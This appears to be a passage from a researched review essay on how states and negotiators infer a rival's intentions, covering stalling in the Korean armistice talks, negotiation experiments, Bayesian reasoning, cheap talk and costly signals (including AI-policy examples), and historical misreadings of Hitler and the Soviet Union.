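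Min argues that an army can use talks to rearm only if they slow the fighting. Talks that the belligerents sought were associated with 43 percent fewer battles, but talks that outsiders prompted, which Min considers most open to abuse, were associated with only 6 percent fewer, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. This result fits the theory less well, since the talks prompted by outsiders gave armies little rest. Governments may have used them more to deflect criticism than to bring up troops.

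### The Korean armistice talks

The Korean War began in June 1950, when North Korea invaded the South. The UN Command, led by the United States, fought for South Korea, and China entered the war on the North's side that autumn. A year later the front had settled near the original border, and each side privately wanted talks but did not want to ask first. A Soviet diplomat's radio appeal in June 1951 allowed talks to start without either side having to ask. Even then, the American commander's reply began, "I am informed that you may wish a meeting". Armistice talks opened on July 10, 1951, and the two sides met 713 times before the armistice of July 1953.

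Both sides stalled in the Korean War armistice talks. In November 1951 the UN Command offered to accept the current front as the armistice line if the two sides reached a full agreement within 30 days. The Communist forces used the month to reinforce and resupply. Chinese and Soviet sources released decades later show that China entered the talks intending to play for time, and that Stalin urged its delegation to hold out because a longer war would drain the United States. The chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff and a senior State Department adviser visited Korea in late 1951 and concluded there was no hurry to settle. They still wanted the talks to continue, largely to placate allies who were calling for diplomacy.

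Min used the transcripts to measure how this behavior changed from day to day. He classified 800 passages by hand, counting a passage as sincere if it dealt only with concrete points on the agenda and as insincere if it contained hostility or obstinacy. A computer program trained on those passages classified the rest, and of 13,526 statements, it labeled 39 percent insincere. When the front had barely moved and casualties had been low, a UN Command statement in the formal full sessions had a 38 percent chance of being sincere. When movement and casualties were both at their highest, the chance was 70 percent. Statements were also more often sincere in low-level meetings between staff officers than in the formal sessions, where the delegates knew newspapers would report what they said.

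Min measured tone, which is an uncertain guide to intention. In February 1952 the Communist delegation calmly proposed the Soviet Union as a neutral supervisor of the armistice, although Soviet pilots were secretly flying for the Communist side. The UN Command took this as a stalling tactic. Min acknowledges that his method could count such a proposal as sincere, but points out that the method would detect the quarrel that followed. After the nomination, the share of statements about the neutral supervisors that it labeled insincere rose from 59 to 81 percent.

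The method can also err in the other direction. The angriest exchanges were mostly about prisoners of war. President Truman objected on moral grounds to sending prisoners home against their will, so the quarrel was at least partly a real disagreement. In *Painful Words*, an earlier article on the same transcripts, Min (2022) interpreted obstinate behavior as a way to signal resolve. A delegation that wants an agreement on good terms also has reason to signal resolve.

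### An experiment with false negotiators

Historians had to wait for archives to learn what China wanted from the Korean talks, but Glozman and colleagues knew their negotiators' objectives because they had assigned them. They divided 38 students of law, business and cognitive science into 19 pairs. In each pair, one student represented a high-tech company that wanted to expand its factory, and the other a government ministry. The two had to agree on the size of a government grant, up to $400 million, and on how many of the new workers the company would hire locally.

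The pairs negotiated by instant message in three 20-minute sessions spread over a week, and could exchange messages between sessions. Either side could break off and turn to another partner, but this option lost value with every minute. In ten pairs, the company's player earned points by reaching an agreement. In the other nine, the company's player learned that the government's negotiator was about to retire and that the successor would offer better terms. This player scored best by reaching the end of the last session without a deal, but got nothing if the government broke off the talks. Nobody told the players which tactics to use, and the government's players did not know that some companies wanted to avoid an agreement.

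Nine of the ten sincere pairs reached an agreement, compared with two of the nine insincere pairs. Of the other seven insincere pairs, five ran out of time, and in two the government broke off the negotiations. The company players also behaved differently during the negotiations.

| Behavior of the company's player | Insincere | Sincere |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to answer a message | 0.55 min | 0.33 min |
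| Time before the first concrete offer | 27 min | 17 min |
| Statements relevant to the deal | 8.0 | 16.6 |
| References to outside constraints | 3 | 0.4 |
| Statements stressing cooperation | 5.44 | 2.20 |
| Last grant demanded | $333 million | $231 million |
| Sent a representative who could not sign | 4 of 9 | 0 of 10 |

Insincere players invented outside constraints, saying that shareholders or superiors limited what they could accept, though their instructions mentioned no such limits. They opened with grant demands similar to those of sincere players and became more demanding toward the end, when the government had less to gain by leaving. They also agreed to every request for further discussion by email but to none for a live chat, which would have given them less time to think.

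The insincere players talked about cooperation more than twice as often as the sincere ones. If a program like the one Min used for Korea had scored these conversations, it might have rated the insincere players as more sincere. The difference is probably that both delegations in Korea were playing to outside audiences and could risk insulting each other, while the company's player had to keep the government from leaving.

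Afterwards, the government's players rated from 1 to 5 how far their partner had wanted "no agreement at all". The average was 2.22 for insincere partners and 2.00 for sincere ones. Ratings of how much the partner had stalled averaged 3.44 and 3.00, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant. Glozman and colleagues suggest that sincere bargainers also delay and make tough demands, so the government's players could mistake a partner who wanted no deal for one who was bargaining hard.

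The partners may still have sensed something, since they rated insincere players less favorably on all 14 scales of feelings and impressions, for example as more frustrating and less professional. But these ratings came from the same few people and tend to move together, so they are much weaker evidence than 14 independent results. When the researchers combined related ratings, none of the differences reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

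The finding that partners couldn't tell is less secure than it looks. With nine or ten people in each group, the difference of 0.22 has a 95 percent margin of error of about 1.2 points either way. The partners of insincere players might have been a full point more suspicious, on a five-point scale, without the experiment showing it. Glozman and colleagues also cite as evidence that only two of the nine governments broke off. But an agreement was worth much more than leaving, so a player with doubts could reasonably have stayed.

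The evidence on behavior is uneven too. Glozman and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction and so make significance easier to reach. Under two-tailed tests, the differences in relevant statements, invented constraints, cooperative talk and the use of representatives would still pass the usual 5 percent threshold, but those in answering time, the timing of the first offer and the last grant demanded would not. The researchers also expected insincere players to cancel the second session more often, but only one player in each group canceled.

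A later experiment supports part of the result. In *Insincere Negotiations*, Kang compared sincere and insincere buyers in a laboratory sample of 133 and warned some of the sellers that their buyer might not be sincere. With sincere buyers, 61 percent of unwarned sellers and 56 percent of warned sellers reached a deal, compared with 16 and 9 percent with insincere buyers. The warning made no significant difference. Insincere buyers could stall by rambling, asking irrelevant questions and deflecting the seller's questions. Kang's figures cover agreements and tactics rather than what sellers believed about their buyers, so the claim that partners can't tell still rests largely on the 19 student pairs.

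Glozman and colleagues advise negotiators to look for several warning signs together, because a sincere party may show any one of them. Their data give a rough estimate of how strongly a single sign indicates insincerity. Six of nine insincere players made their first concrete offer only when the other side asked for one, compared with one of nine sincere players, so the sign was six times as common among insincere players. An observer who began 50 percent sure of the partner's sincerity would be about 14 percent sure after seeing this sign, and one who began 90 percent sure would still be 60 percent sure. If one more sincere player had waited to be asked, the sign would have been only three times as common among insincere players.

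A party that knew about this sign could easily avoid it by making an early offer that the other side could not accept. Three of the insincere players did something close to this, making their first offers fairly early but naming figures outside the permitted range, such as a $500 million grant.

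## When do words and actions reveal what a rival wants?

A warning sign is useful only if insincere rivals show it more often than sincere ones, as in the negotiation experiments. The same holds for promises, threats and military moves, and Bayes's rule gives the amount by which each should change an observer's mind. In words, the probability that a rival is sincere after it does something is the share of sincere rivals among all the rivals that would do it. In symbols, with *S* for a sincere rival, *I* for an insincere one and *E* for the evidence:

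*P*(*S* | *E*) = *P*(*E* | *S*)*P*(*S*) / [*P*(*E* | *S*)*P*(*S*) + *P*(*E* | *I*)*P*(*I*)]

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rival is sincere. Out of 1,000 such rivals, 300 would be sincere and 700 insincere. The rival promises not to build a certain weapon, a promise that 95 percent of sincere rivals and 90 percent of insincere ones would make. That is 285 sincere rivals and 630 insincere ones, so the chance that this rival is sincere is 285 in 915, or about 31 percent. Now suppose the rival also has a factory that could make the weapon. If 60 percent of sincere rivals and 10 percent of insincere ones would dismantle it, that is 180 sincere rivals and 70 insincere ones, so seeing the factory dismantled would raise the estimate from 30 to 72 percent.

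The calculation is shorter in odds. The observer begins with odds of 3 to 7 that the rival is sincere and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the rival is sincere divided by its probability if the rival is not. For the promise the ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06, so the odds barely change. For the factory the ratio is 6, which turns 3 to 7 into 18 to 7.

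A rival's failure to act is also evidence. Only 5 percent of sincere rivals and 10 percent of insincere ones would decline to make the promise, so a refusal halves the odds that the rival is sincere and lowers the estimated probability to about 18 percent. Making the promise would barely change the estimate.

All these percentages are judgments, and the hardest to make is often the share of insincere rivals that would also dismantle the factory. If that share is 30 percent, perhaps because they have another factory, the estimate rises to only 46 percent. The starting estimate matters too. An observer who first gave the rival a 5 percent chance of being sincere should raise that to only 24 percent after the factory comes down. Two governments that start with different estimates can therefore reason correctly about the same act and still disagree about what the rival wants.

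### Why talk should tell an observer nothing

Little's *Bayesian explanations for persuasion* describes the central puzzle of persuasion as why anyone would listen to a speaker who they know is trying to change their mind. The puzzle is sharpest for cheap talk, which a speaker can make without sacrifice whether it is true or false. If observers believed every rival that claimed peaceful aims, insincere rivals would make the claim too, an outcome game theorists call pooling. Observers could then learn no more from the claim than from the calls for a halt in the technology race.

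Cheap talk can be informative when speaker and listener share some interests. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, gives the example of a person applying for a job with an airline. Applicants usually have reason to exaggerate their experience to get a better-paid position. But an applicant for a pilot's job who lies about flying hours may end up in a crash, so the employer can put some trust in what applicants say. In the economic models Trager reviews, cheap talk can be more precise the more closely the two sides' interests agree, and it conveys nothing when their interests are wholly opposed. Most rivals fall somewhere in between, since both would usually like to avoid a war.

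### Threats that cost nothing to make

In the autumn of 1876, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied that it could not guarantee its neutrality and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against its interests. The reply was private, so German leaders risked nothing with their own public, and it was too vague for anyone to prove later that they had bluffed. Even so, from then on Russia expected Germany to support Austria. According to one Russian diplomat, Russia gave up the idea of declaring war because of Bismarck's warning.

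Trager explains the case by how Russia might have responded. In most earlier models, a state that receives a threat can only give way or stand firm. In Trager's model, it can also prepare for conflict, for example by building arms, finding new allies or striking first. A threat may get a state what it wants, but it may also create a better-armed enemy. Germany feared that even a hint of a threat would push Russia into an alliance with France. Because Germany gave the hint anyway, Russia could infer that Germany cared a good deal about Austria.

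Suppose a state wants to stop its neighbor from attacking an ally. The neighbor holds back 20 percent of the time without a threat and 70 percent of the time with one. If the neighbor defies the threat, it also joins a hostile alliance, a loss of 20 for the threatening state. Ignoring losses from war, the threat adds a 50 percent chance of saving the ally and a 30 percent chance of losing 20, so it is worth making only if the state values the ally at more than 12. The neighbor can therefore infer from the threat that the state values the ally that much, even though making the threat did the state no direct harm. If the neighbor could not retaliate, every state that cared about the ally at all would make the threat.

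In the same model, a state that is ready to fight sometimes keeps quiet. A threat would give the other side time to prepare, so the state may prefer to attack by surprise, even though the other side might have given way if warned. An observer should therefore be careful about reading silence as indifference.

Trager's argument depends on what the listener will do next, while the political scientist Anne Sartori's, in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005), depends on the speaker's reputation for honesty. A state caught bluffing will be harder to believe in the next dispute, so states have reason to save their threats for issues they would fight over. Suppose a bluff has an expected gain of 10 in the current dispute and an even chance of being exposed, after which the state would lose 4 in each later dispute from not being believed. The expected loss is 2 for each later dispute, so bluffing is worthwhile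 only if the state expects fewer than five of them. Reputation therefore gives a state little reason to be honest if it does not expect to need others' trust for much longer.

Sartori tested the argument on militarized disputes between 1816 and 1993. According to Tingley and Walter's *Can Cheap Talk Deter?* (2011), she found that diplomacy could change an adversary's mind about fighting, but only if the speaker had already built credibility through the costly use of force. Trager accepts that reputation matters in diplomacy, but doubts that it explains the German reply of 1876, which was too noncommittal to put much reputation at risk.

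Tingley and Walter tried to remove both influences in a laboratory game. Sixteen students played defenders and 16 played entrants. Each defender faced eight entrants in turn, and each entrant decided whether to challenge. One-third of the defenders were strong, meaning they earned more by fighting a challenger than by giving way. The rest were weak and earned 160 points for giving way but 70 for fighting. Entrants knew these proportions and could see how a defender had treated earlier entrants, but didn't know whether the defender was strong or weak.

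The students played this game five times without any communication. In a further set of games, each defender had to send every entrant a message saying whether it would fight. Only that entrant saw the message, and the two met once in each game, so a defender could not gain a reputation for keeping its word. In theory the messages should have made no difference, because every defender had reason to threaten. Defenders did threaten in 91 percent of cases, but the threats still deterred entrants. In the first round, 83 percent of entrants challenged when there were no messages, compared with 38 percent of those who received a threat.

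The effect faded after the second round, once entrants could judge a defender by its conduct. When they were weak, the same defenders were also on average 16 percentage points more likely to fight in the first round if they could issue threats, although with so few participants the result falls just short of the usual threshold for significance.

The experiment shows that messages costing nothing to send can affect behavior, but it is much weaker evidence that they reveal a rival's type. Even if every strong defender threatened, so many weak ones did too that a threat could raise the chance that a defender was strong only from 33 to about 37 percent. The theory also predicts that entrants will stay out in the first round whether or not they receive a threat, because even a weak defender gains by fighting early and looking strong. The 83 percent who challenged departed from this prediction,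 and the threats may simply have made them more careful. Tingley and Walter think that defenders used threats to show that they understood the game, and suggest that some people dislike lying or being inconsistent. Every student first played without messages, so practice may explain some of the change, though the researchers doubt that it explains most of it.

### Costly signals

An observer can learn more from an act that an insincere rival would find too burdensome. *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014), a set of lecture notes, uses car warranties as an example. Any manufacturer can call its cars reliable, but a ten-year warranty costs little if the cars seldom break down and a great deal if they often do, so a company with unreliable cars will offer a shorter one.

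Slantchev also works through a crisis in which a challenger can escalate or leave things as they are. The challenger's payoff is 10 if it gets its way, −10 if it backs down, and 0 if it leaves things as they are. A tough challenger will fight if the other side resists, and a weak one will back down. If escalating reduces the tough challenger's payoff by 5 and the weak one's by 11, the weak one would end up with −1 even if the other side gave in at once. It therefore never escalates, and anyone who sees an escalation knows that the challenger is tough.

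If escalation lowers the weak challenger's payoff by only 7, the challenger gains 3 when the other side gives in and loses 17 when the other side resists. It will then bluff if it thinks the chance of resistance is below 15 percent, compared with 50 percent if escalation did not lower its payoff. A reduction too small to separate the types completely can still discourage some bluffs.

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) described two ways a state can make a signal costly. It can sink costs by spending something it cannot get back, whatever it does later, or tie its hands by arranging to suffer a penalty if it goes back on its word. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) distinguished signals by when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on its later conduct, which together give four mechanisms.

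| | Sender pays whatever it does later | Cost depends on whether it keeps its word |
|---|---|---|
| Sender pays now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| Sender pays later | Installment costs | Tied hands |

Quek wrote mainly about threats, but the same reasoning applies to promises. Suppose two states, one sincere and one insincere, could each promise not to deploy a weapon, and the other side's trust is worth 10 to either of them. The sincere state does not want to deploy. The insincere state intends to deploy whether or not it makes the promise, and would gain 25 from doing so. *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, gives examples of each mechanism from AI policy.

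**Tied hands.** A penalty for breaking the promise does not affect the sincere state, which will keep its promise. The insincere state gets 25 if it stays silent and 35 minus the penalty if it promises and then deploys, so a penalty above 10 deters it from making the promise. A less determined state, to which deploying is worth only 6, does best to make the promise and keep it when the penalty is 7. Its promise is then reliable, but an observer who took it as proof of peaceful aims would be wrong.

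CSET's examples of tied hands include public commitments to test and evaluate AI models. The penalty for breaking such a commitment depends on somebody noticing a skipped test and being able to punish the developer.

**Sunk costs.** Both the sincere and the insincere state will accept any cost below 10 to gain the other side's trust, so a sunk cost can separate them only if trust is worth less to the insincere state or the act costs it more. If its deception could last only a short time, for example, trust might be worth only 4 to it, and only the sincere state would accept a cost of 6. Trust can also be worth more to the insincere state. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) argue that a state on its way to overwhelming AI power would gain more from avoiding a preventive attack if it were aggressive, so an aggressive state would match any sunk or installment cost that a peaceful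 one accepted.

CSET lists large investments in facilities for testing AI as a sunk cost. But a developer that mainly wants to win the race may need such facilities too, in which case building them would be weak evidence of caution.

**Installment costs** are future costs that the sender will have to pay whatever happens. Quek's example is an American nuclear base in an allied country. The money already spent on building it is a sunk cost, and the expense and risk of running it are installment costs. An insincere state will not copy the signal if it cannot stop paying and the total is more than trust is worth to it. Suppose the signal costs 2 a year for four years, and trust is worth 4 to the insincere state. It will not send the signal if it has to pay all 8, but it will if it can stop after a year, because it then gains the trust for 2.

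CSET's examples are long-term verification of AI systems and tools to account for the use of AI chips in data centers. Both also let outsiders see some of what the developer is doing, which may be more useful than the evidence that it was willing to accept the burden.

**Reducible costs.** The sender pays up front but can recover the cost later by keeping its promise, as with a refundable deposit. A deposit of more than 10 would keep the insincere state from making the promise. Unlike tied hands, a deposit doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to punish the state later. The sincere state gets its money back, but it has to be able to afford the deposit until then.

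Preparing for war can also show that a state is willing to fight. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States evacuated military families from its base at Guantánamo. This would not help win a war, but it reduced the harm a war would do to Americans, which made the threat to fight more believable. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also received an intelligence report that American hospitals had orders to prepare for casualties, shortly before he wrote to propose a peaceful settlement.

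CSET gives the example of investing in more interpretable AI models, whose workings people can inspect. A developer might recover this expense if customers or regulators later came to favor such models. But it might recover just as much after breaking its other promises, in which case the investment would give it no added reason to keep them.

Quek found some evidence that people respond differently to the mechanisms. He told 1,707 American adults that a country had threatened war at a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and asked how likely it was to carry out the threat. Raising the cost from 0 to 2 made the threat significantly more credible only when the cost was reducible. A cost of 10 made the threat more credible than a cost of 0 under every mechanism except installments. Quek told respondents exactly what each signal cost, but real governments seldom know this about a rival.

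The sender may also misjudge what observers will notice. CSET warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments. American statements on "democratic AI", which tie the technology to human rights and privacy, may strain relations with partners that do not share those values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy.

### Why reassurance is harder than showing resolve

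Most of this evidence concerns threats, and it doesn't carry over easily to promises of restraint. States have a reason to threaten honestly, because a false threat may provoke the other side into arming. But a state that makes a false promise wants the other side to believe it and relax. Yoder argues that reassurance is harder than showing resolve because of shifts in power, the risks that honest states run when they cooperate, and doubt about which issue motivated an act.

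A rising state has reason to cooperate while it is weak, whatever it wants. Open hostility could provoke stronger states to stop its rise, so a hostile state may do better to wait. If 95 percent of friendly rising states and 90 percent of hostile ones cooperate while they are weak, an observer should learn as little from their cooperation as from the promise not to build a weapon. If the state were strong enough to do as it liked, perhaps 90 percent of friendly states and 20 percent of hostile ones would cooperate. Cooperation would then raise an observer's estimate that the state is friendly from 30 percent to 66 percent.

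Yoder thinks this is why American observers found it so hard to judge China in the early 2000s. China had not yet done much to challenge the existing order, but even a China that wanted to overturn it would have had reason to cooperate, since cooperation let its economy keep growing without opposition. Power shifts have the opposite effect on threats, because a rising state that is willing to fight over something while it is weak will be even more willing later.

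Cooperation can also be dangerous for a friendly state. It might cut its army, give up a chance to expand, accept an arms control agreement that favors its rival or buy less efficient defensive weapons. Each of these would help convince the rival but leave the state more exposed to the rival or to a third country. Suppose only 15 percent of friendly states would risk deep cuts in their armies, compared with 3 percent of hostile ones. An observer who thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state is friendly should raise that estimate to 68 percent if the state makes such cuts. But most friendly states would not make them, so if there are no cuts, the observer should lower the estimate only to 27 percent.

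Supporting international institutions is less dangerous, but a friendly state may still prefer to let others support them. In the late nineteenth century, Britain could not easily tell whether the United States, a rising power with protective tariffs, also wanted an open world economy. The United States could benefit from British openness without lowering its own tariffs, so the tariffs were weak evidence that it opposed an open system.

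States can show resolve more easily than restraint. A leader can publicly promise to stand firm, and voters may punish a leader who then backs down, a penalty political scientists call an audience cost. A resolved leader never backs down and so avoids the penalty. Voters are less likely to punish a leader for breaking a promise of restraint to a rival, particularly if they distrust the rival. Experiments that Yoder cites found that audience costs for promises of restraint are weaker than those for threats, or do not exist. However, Patell and Guest cite a 2025 survey experiment by Takei in which audience costs could make such promises credible.

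A state that buys weapons to show resolve recovers some of the expense if it does intend to fight, because the weapons also help it do so. An honest state that disarms to show goodwill has fewer weapons if it turns out to be wrong about its rival.

Even when a state's act is clearly cooperative or hostile, observers may not know which aim explains it. China's claims in the South China Sea could reflect a wish for natural resources, regional military power, control over shipping or national prestige. The United States has much less reason to worry about resources and prestige than about military power and shipping. A state with broad ambitions therefore has reason to say its motives are local, as Nazi Germany did when it presented its expansion in the 1930s as reunifying ethnic Germans.

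The same doubt can make a friendly state look hostile. In the late nineteenth century, the United States and Britain had several disputes in the Western Hemisphere over matters that the Americans cared about much more than the British did. As American power grew, these disputes ended in the United States' favor, and the two countries agreed on most of the wider issues that remained. The disputes had been poor evidence of what the United States wanted from the rest of the world.

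States have more reason to be open about their priorities when they are bargaining than when they are trying to reassure a rival. A state that says it cares more about one issue than another lowers its chance of winning the lesser one, and this sacrifice makes the statement believable. In the 1960s the United States acknowledged that it would back down over Czechoslovakia, which made its commitment to Berlin more credible. Cheap talk in bargaining can therefore help show which issue lies behind a threat or an arms buildup. A state trying to reassure a rival cannot remove doubt this way, because a hostile state would also claim to care only about issues that matter little to the rival.

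### The case for optimism

Andrew Kydd and Charles Glaser, who both replied to Rosato in 2015, are more hopeful. Kydd wrote in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) that cooperative signals that distinguish friendly states from hostile ones "will always be available". He thought that if reassurance fails, the natural conclusion is that at least one side was hostile. Glaser has argued that a state can show peaceful aims by cutting arms unilaterally and choosing defensive weapons. Both accept that choosing defensive weapons is a sacrifice when offensive ones work better.

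Kydd suggests that two states might begin with a trade treaty and, if both keep it, go on to a security treaty. Suppose that 80 percent of friendly states and 50 percent of hostile ones cooperate at each step, so that a friendly state is 1.6 times as likely to cooperate as a hostile one. If the steps are independent, an observer who began 30 percent sure that the other state was friendly would be 64 percent sure after it cooperated three times and 82 percent sure after five.

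The result depends on the steps being independent. A hostile state that is waiting until it is stronger will take every step for the same reason it took the first, so the later steps add no evidence and the observer should stay at about 41 percent. The method also assumes that a state's attitude to trade is a good guide to its attitude to security, but Yoder's point about different issues is that it may not be.

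Yoder's more limited optimism rests partly on formal models with shifting power. In these models, signals are often still informative enough to prevent a full preventive war between friendly states, though not all of the wasteful competition short of war. But Yoder would interpret a failure to reassure differently from Kydd. If safe and convincing signals were always available, perhaps 90 percent of friendly states and 10 percent of hostile ones would send them. An observer who initially saw a 30 percent chance that the other state was friendly should then lower that estimate to less than 5 percent after seeing no signal. If friendly states were as afraid of disarming as in the earlier example, the observer should lower it only to 27 percent. How much a missing signal reveals depends on what a friendly state in the rival's position would have risked by sending it.

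## Why do leaders and intelligence agencies misread rivals?

A costly signal works only if the people receiving it notice it and see why a dishonest rival would not have sent it. Yarhi-Milo searched archives to find out what evidence these people use. Her article draws on more than 30,000 documents and intelligence reports, along with interviews with former officials. It covers British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union under Jimmy Carter and during Ronald Reagan's second term.

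Yarhi-Milo tested three explanations of how observers judge a rival's aims. In the capabilities thesis, they look at the size and growth rate of its armed forces. In the behavior thesis, they look at costly acts other than arming, such as invading a country, withdrawing from one or signing a binding treaty. Her own explanation, the selective attention thesis, is that leaders and intelligence agencies pick out different evidence, and that both can overlook costly signals.

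In her account, leaders interpret a rival's behavior according to what they already expect. An official who distrusts a rival tends to take a friendly gesture as a trick or as a response to economic trouble. Leaders also have their own theories about which signs matter. Someone who believes that governments start wars to distract their people from unrest will see riots in a rival's capital as a warning, while a colleague who doubts the theory will ignore them. Finally, leaders favor vivid information, which is concrete, personal and emotionally involving. The main example is a face-to-face meeting, which requires almost no sacrifice from the other side but can impress a leader more than a reliable table of missile numbers.

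Intelligence agencies spend most of their effort on weapons, which are hard to hide and which analysts can count year after year. The agencies have no straightforward method for finding out what a rival wants, so they rely on the work they know best. George Tenet, a former Director of Central Intelligence, said that intelligence is much better at "counting heads than divining what is going on inside them".

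### British views of Hitler

In the mid-1930s most British ministers thought that Germany wanted limited changes to its borders, and accepted Adolf Hitler's assurances that he had no territorial ambitions in the west beyond the Rhineland. Robert Vansittart, the most senior official at the Foreign Office, had concluded by mid-1934 that Hitler meant to overturn the order in Eastern Europe, and soon. He based this in large part on Hitler's writings and speeches, and also on the militarization of German society.

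German troops entered the Rhineland in March 1936, in breach of the Treaty of Versailles. Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, decided that Germany could no longer be trusted to keep its agreements, but Neville Chamberlain and other ministers saw no sign of wider aims. Chamberlain had become prime minister by the time Germany annexed Austria in March 1938, but he did not change his mind. He reasoned that Hitler wanted to bring all Germans into one state and would not want other nationalities in it.

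Chamberlain met Hitler three times that September, during the crisis over the Sudetenland, a largely German-speaking part of Czechoslovakia. He wrote to his sister that, despite the hardness he saw in Hitler's face, he thought Hitler "could be relied upon". Some of his ministers thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence than this impression. Lord Halifax, who had replaced Eden, came to distrust Hitler during the crisis because Hitler was dictating terms as if he had already won a war. Chamberlain called Halifax's change of view "a horrible blow". When Germany occupied the Czech lands in March 1939, Chamberlain concluded that he could not deal with a man who had disregarded all his assurances.

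Britain's Chiefs of Staff judged the German threat by Germany's readiness for war. They thought Germany was unlikely to risk war while it was weaker, and they became more alarmed as it rearmed. In April 1938 they estimated that it would not be ready before January 1942. Yarhi-Milo is cautious about this part of the case because the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence and the chiefs seldom discussed Hitler's long-term aims.

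### American views of the Soviet Union

In Carter's first year, his two main foreign policy advisers, Zbigniew Brzezinski and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance, were both fairly hopeful about Soviet cooperation, but by mid-1978 they held opposing views. In February 1978 Brzezinski gave Carter a table that sorted Soviet conduct into benign, neutral and malignant. It did not mention Soviet military strength. When Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia drive out a Somali army, Brzezinski thought the intervention was part of a larger Soviet plan, while Vance thought Moscow was exploiting an opportunity. Carter wavered, but still thought Soviet aims were opportunistic.

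After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter said that nothing else during his time in office had changed his opinion of Soviet goals so dramatically. Yarhi-Milo thinks he reacted this way partly because he felt personally betrayed. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna six months earlier and believed that they had reached an understanding. Vance did not change his opinion in this way. He considered the invasion an aberration with mainly defensive motives, although Moscow had not sacrificed more for any other action in years.

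The intelligence agencies disagreed with one another too. The CIA and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought Soviet aims were opportunistic, while the military agencies thought they were expansionist. But all of them based their judgments on Soviet power. Agencies that believed Moscow was confident in its strength predicted a more aggressive foreign policy than agencies that rated its strength lower.

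The positions reversed under Reagan, when the costly signals were friendly. In 1987 Gorbachev accepted American terms for eliminating intermediate-range missiles. The next spring he began withdrawing from Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections and an independent judiciary. Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz, decided that Soviet aims had changed. Reagan also gave weight to acts that demanded little of Moscow, such as starting to grant exit permits to people on lists he had given Gorbachev. After four summits, Reagan called Gorbachev a friend.

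Weinberger still wrote in 1990 that neither the missile treaty nor the withdrawal from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had given up its "long-term aggressive designs". American intelligence analysts had held much the same view through 1987 and 1988, when they described Gorbachev's initiatives as tactics to relieve the Soviet economy and weaken Western support for new weapons. They did not revise their view of Soviet objectives until mid-1989. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell, they still warned that an unprovoked attack on Western Europe was possible.

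The analysts had overestimated Soviet forces and military spending, which led them to overstate Soviet hostility. Their reasoning was also partly circular, because they used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project Soviet forces and then used the projections as evidence of those intentions.

Leaders and agencies seldom listened to each other, though they might have corrected each other's mistakes. Shultz said he had little confidence in intelligence reports on the Soviet Union. Stansfield Turner, Carter's intelligence director, found it hard to contradict the president because Carter had met Brezhnev and he had not.

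### How the rival explanations fared

Yarhi-Milo checked whether opinions changed when each explanation predicted, and whether officials cited the evidence it predicted. The table summarizes her verdicts.

| Explanation | Political leaders | Intelligence agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Weak support | Consistent |
| Behavior | Moderate support | Weak support |
| Selective attention | Strong support | Consistent |

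The evidence on agencies fits both the capabilities thesis and her own, since both predict that analysts will count weapons. The contrast with leaders favors hers, because leaders had access to the same figures and hardly used them. In the 1930s, German rearmament alarmed British ministers and limited their options, but they did not treat it as the main evidence of what Hitler wanted.

Yarhi-Milo's case for vivid impressions is weaker. It relies heavily on leaders' own accounts of what persuaded them, and a president may find it easier to tell the public that he trusts a man he has met than to explain a change of policy. The timing in Reagan's case also fits her argument poorly. He met Gorbachev in 1985 and 1986 but still regarded Soviet aims as expansionist until mid-1987, when Gorbachev was beginning to make concessions that required real sacrifices. The meetings may have helped Reagan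 believe the concessions, as she suggests, but they did not change his mind by themselves.

She does not claim that costly signals never work, and some of the sharpest changes of opinion followed invasions. She also does not try to establish who was right about Hitler or the Soviet leaders, because that would require knowing what those leaders believed about their own intentions. All three cases concern democracies assessing dictatorships, because the archives of other governments are too thin for this kind of research.

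### Character and circumstance

Jervis described many of these habits in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He argued that people fit new information to what they already believe and see a rival's conduct as more planned and coordinated than it is. He also argued that governments tend to credit their own policy when a rival does what they want, but blame the rival's nature when it does something unwelcome, overlooking their own part in provoking it.

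Psychologists have found a related tendency in the laboratory, called the fundamental attribution error, in which people underestimate how far circumstances explain what others do. Jones and Harris (1967) asked students to read essays for or against Fidel Castro, the Cuban leader, and guess the writers' real opinions on a scale from 10 to 70, where 70 was most favorable to Castro. When the writers had chosen their side, the average guesses were about 60 for the pro-Castro essays and 17 for the anti-Castro essays. When the students knew that the writers had been told which side to take, the averages were 44 and 23, so about half of the gap remained even though an assigned essay is weak evidence of its writer's opinion.

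An observer with a hostile image of a rival tends to attribute its hostile acts to its character, and its friendly acts to weakness, lack of money or scheming. The political scientist Ole Holsti described an extreme example in *The Belief System and National Images* (1962), a study of the public statements of John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959. When Dulles saw Soviet hostility decline, he put it down to Soviet weakness and failure, and his overall opinion of the Soviet Union hardly changed. In 1956, after Moscow announced that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles replied that he would rather have the men standing guard than making atomic bombs.

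Scholars call this the "inherent bad faith" image. It leaves a rival with no way to show goodwill, because leaders take a concession as proof that pressure is working and a refusal as proof of hostility. However, Holsti worked from public statements, and Dulles had reason to sound firm to allies and voters. Dulles may also have been partly right, since the Soviet leadership did want workers for its economy and was relying more on nuclear weapons.

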